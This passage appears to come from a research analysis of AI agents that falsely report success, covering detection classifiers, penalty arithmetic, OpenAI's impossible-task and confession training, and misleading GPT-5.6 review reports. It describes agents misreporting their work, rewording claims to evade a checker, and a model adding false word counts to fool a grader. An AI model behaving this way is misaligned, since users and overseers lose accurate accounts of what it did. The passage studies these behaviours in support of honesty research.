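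The τ²-bench classifier's practical advantage over judges is also smaller than the reported detection rates suggest. When each method flagged 10% of the runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%, a five- to sixfold difference. But the reported figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. The classifier was still better, although half of the runs it flagged were false alarms.

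The mix of domains may also have helped the classifier. Telecom supplied 44% of the successful runs on τ²-bench but only 15 of the 616 false successes. Ranking every telecom run as less suspicious than every other run would alone give an AUROC of about 0.71. This can't explain the whole result, because the classifier scored 0.83 on what appears to be the judges' sample, which was balanced across domains. Combining its score with the judge's raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.855.

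Advani's labelling of the runs may also have made the task easier. He identified false successes by their wording but set no wording requirement for true successes, so the classifier could score somewhat better by learning the labelling rule. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases barely changed its score, but other words can carry much of the same information.

When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC dropped to about 0.69. This is the fairest comparison with a judge that has had no training on the domain, and the classifier did only slightly better than such a judge. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, a simple linear classifier brought the AUROC back up to 0.83.

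A classifier like this could help decide which runs a person should review, but it would make a poor training reward. It has learned which words tend to accompany false claims, and the agent chooses the words. If training penalized "Your refund has been successfully processed", the agent could learn to write "You'll see the $60 back on your card this week" and still not issue the refund. Honest agents that use the usual phrases would also lose reward.

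Advani's rewriting test shows how easily this could happen. GPT-4o turned 50 honest failures into confident claims of success, and the classifier flagged only 10 as false successes. Every rewritten run had failed and now ended in a false claim, so those 10 flags were correct and the classifier missed the other 40. Advani instead counts the 10 as cases in which the rewriting fooled the classifier. The rewrites weren't designed to avoid the classifier, whereas an agent in training would learn to avoid it.

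### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose a claim checker catches a share d of false claims of success, and each one it catches costs the agent λ. As before, f₁ is the chance that a failed run passes if the agent claims success, and f₀ is the chance if it admits failure. A false claim then earns an average of f₁ − λd and an admission earns f₀. Overclaiming stops paying when

λd > f₁ − f₀

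If the gap is 0.24, as in Advani's rewriting test, and the checker catches 60% of false claims, the penalty must be greater than 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.40. For example, if f₁ is 0.29 and f₀ is 0.05, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the average reward for a false claim to 0.29 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.01, below the 0.05 for an admission.

Withholding the reward for a pass when the checker catches a false claim may not be enough. If the judge and the checker make their mistakes independently, a false claim passes the judge and escapes the checker 0.29 × 0.4 = 12% of the time. An admission passes only 5% of the time, so the agent also has to be penalized when it is caught.

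A penalty for false success claims also lets the agent learn from tasks it always fails, where a correct outcome test gives every attempt 0. For example, four of eight failed attempts might end in false claims of success and the other four in admissions of failure. If the checker catches three of the false claims and subtracts 0.5 for each, the false claims earn an average of −0.375 and the admissions earn 0, so training makes admissions more likely.

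The condition must hold for every kind of false claim the agent might try, not just on average. If some wording lowers the catch rate from 60% to 20%, the penalty for that wording would have to exceed 1.20. Under a penalty of 0.5, the agent could learn to use that wording. A checker that compares the claim with tool results is harder to evade by rewording than one that reads only the claim, but developers would still have to keep measuring d as the agent changes.

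Wrongly flagged true claims limit how large the penalty can be. Let e be the share of true claims of success that the checker flags, and g the increase in a successful run's chance of passing when the agent reports the success. An honest report pays only if λe is less than g. The penalty therefore has to satisfy

(f₁ − f₀) / d < λ < g / e

Suppose the judge passes 90% of successful runs with a report of success and 80% without one, so g is 0.10. The other figures are the same as before.

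| True claims wrongly flagged | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 33% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In the last row, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to stop false claims would also train the agent not to report its successes.

Long reports make wrong flags more likely. If a report contains ten true claims and the checker independently flags each one 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong flag is about 40%. An agent that loses reward for any flagged claim would learn to write short, vague reports. That would reduce explicit overclaims but could increase omissions, so the reward should also depend on whether the report discloses unfinished work. Similarly, penalising all uncheckable claims would discourage useful statements, such as how long refunds usually take, but ignoring them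 would leave invented promises unpenalised.

### Rewarding admissions on impossible tasks

Developers can also raise the reward for admitting failure. In the example above, a bonus greater than 0.24 for each admission would give honesty a higher reward than a false claim, even without a checker. But the agent might then give up too easily. With a bonus of 0.5, an admission earns 0.55 on average and a reported success earns 0.90. An agent with a 5% chance of success would gain less than 0.02 on average by trying the task before admitting failure, so even a small penalty for long runs could teach it to give up at once.

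OpenAI avoided part of this problem by using tasks that the model could not complete, where giving up was the right response. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave GPT-5's reasoning model coding tasks without the necessary network or hardware access, browsing tasks with broken tools, and questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The table shows how often the new model and its predecessor, o3, gave responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

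| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI also used a monitor that read the models' private reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. OpenAI estimated that 81% of the flags were correct and that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses.

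These are large improvements, but we can't tell how much of them came from the new training. The two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI reports no results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the impossible tasks. The tests also closely resemble the training. The flag rate in ordinary conversations fell by 56%, compared with 64% to 90% for deception on the three tests, so the benefit may be smaller in situations less like the training.

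The results also don't show how often the new model gives up on tasks it could finish. On AbstentionBench, which includes many questions without a proper answer, the model declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, up from 44% for o3. OpenAI doesn't report how often it declined questions it should have answered.

### Confessions with a separate reward

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another OpenAI method, in which a version of GPT-5's reasoning model, when asked, writes a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model can admit to cheating without lowering that reward.

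In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right, which could make a careless grader believe it had followed the instruction. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not. The false counts are much like a false closing report, because in both the model claims to have met a requirement that it missed.

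Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of all responses. The share of misbehaviour it did not confess would be about 9% if it had misbehaved in half of its responses, and 22% if it had misbehaved in a fifth.

OpenAI also trained the model's answers and confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The answers scored higher with that grader but lower with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed nearly every time it had broken an instruction. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that convinces the grader. It calls this a key assumption, and the experiments were small.

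Confessions do not remove the incentive to mislead the user. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare the method to an anonymous tip line, except that a model that reports itself also keeps the reward for its original bad behaviour. In the kettle run, the agent could tell the customer that the refund had gone through and then admit in its confession that the refund call had failed, and the gap between f₁ and f₀ would not change.

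A judge that read the agent's confession would be less likely to pass the run, which would be useful in evaluation. Using that verdict as the training reward would again penalize the agent for confessing, and could teach it to leave its failures out of the confession too. Confessions also depend on what the model knows. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed an error. An agent that repeats a subagent's false report may not know there is anything to confess.

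### Why GPT-5.6's misleading reports don't settle the question

Smyth and colleagues collected 219 incomplete file reviews from the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after it introduced the training on impossible tasks. Even so, 205 of the reviews (93.6%) had misleading reports. In 106, the model falsely claimed full coverage, and in the other 99 it did not disclose that the review was incomplete.

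The training did not solve the problem. It may have lowered the rate, but Smyth and colleagues could not tell because they had no version of GPT-5.6 without the training to compare against.

The file reviews also called for a different kind of honesty. OpenAI had rewarded the model for recognising that something prevented it from finishing. But nothing prevented the agents in these reviews from reading every file, so "I cannot complete this task" would have been untrue. An honest agent would have admitted that it could have read the remaining files but did not, and training on impossible tasks may give it little practice at that.

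The rates are not comparable with OpenAI's either. The 93.6% covers only reviews that the agents left incomplete, and it includes omissions. Of all 300 GPT-5.6 reviews, 68% had misleading reports. OpenAI's 2.1% covers all responses in a set of mostly ordinary conversations, where a model may seldom have unfinished work to misreport.

A comparison of the same model with and without the training would have to include both impossible tasks and long but feasible ones. It would have to count false claims, omissions, and the times each version gave up on work it could have finished.
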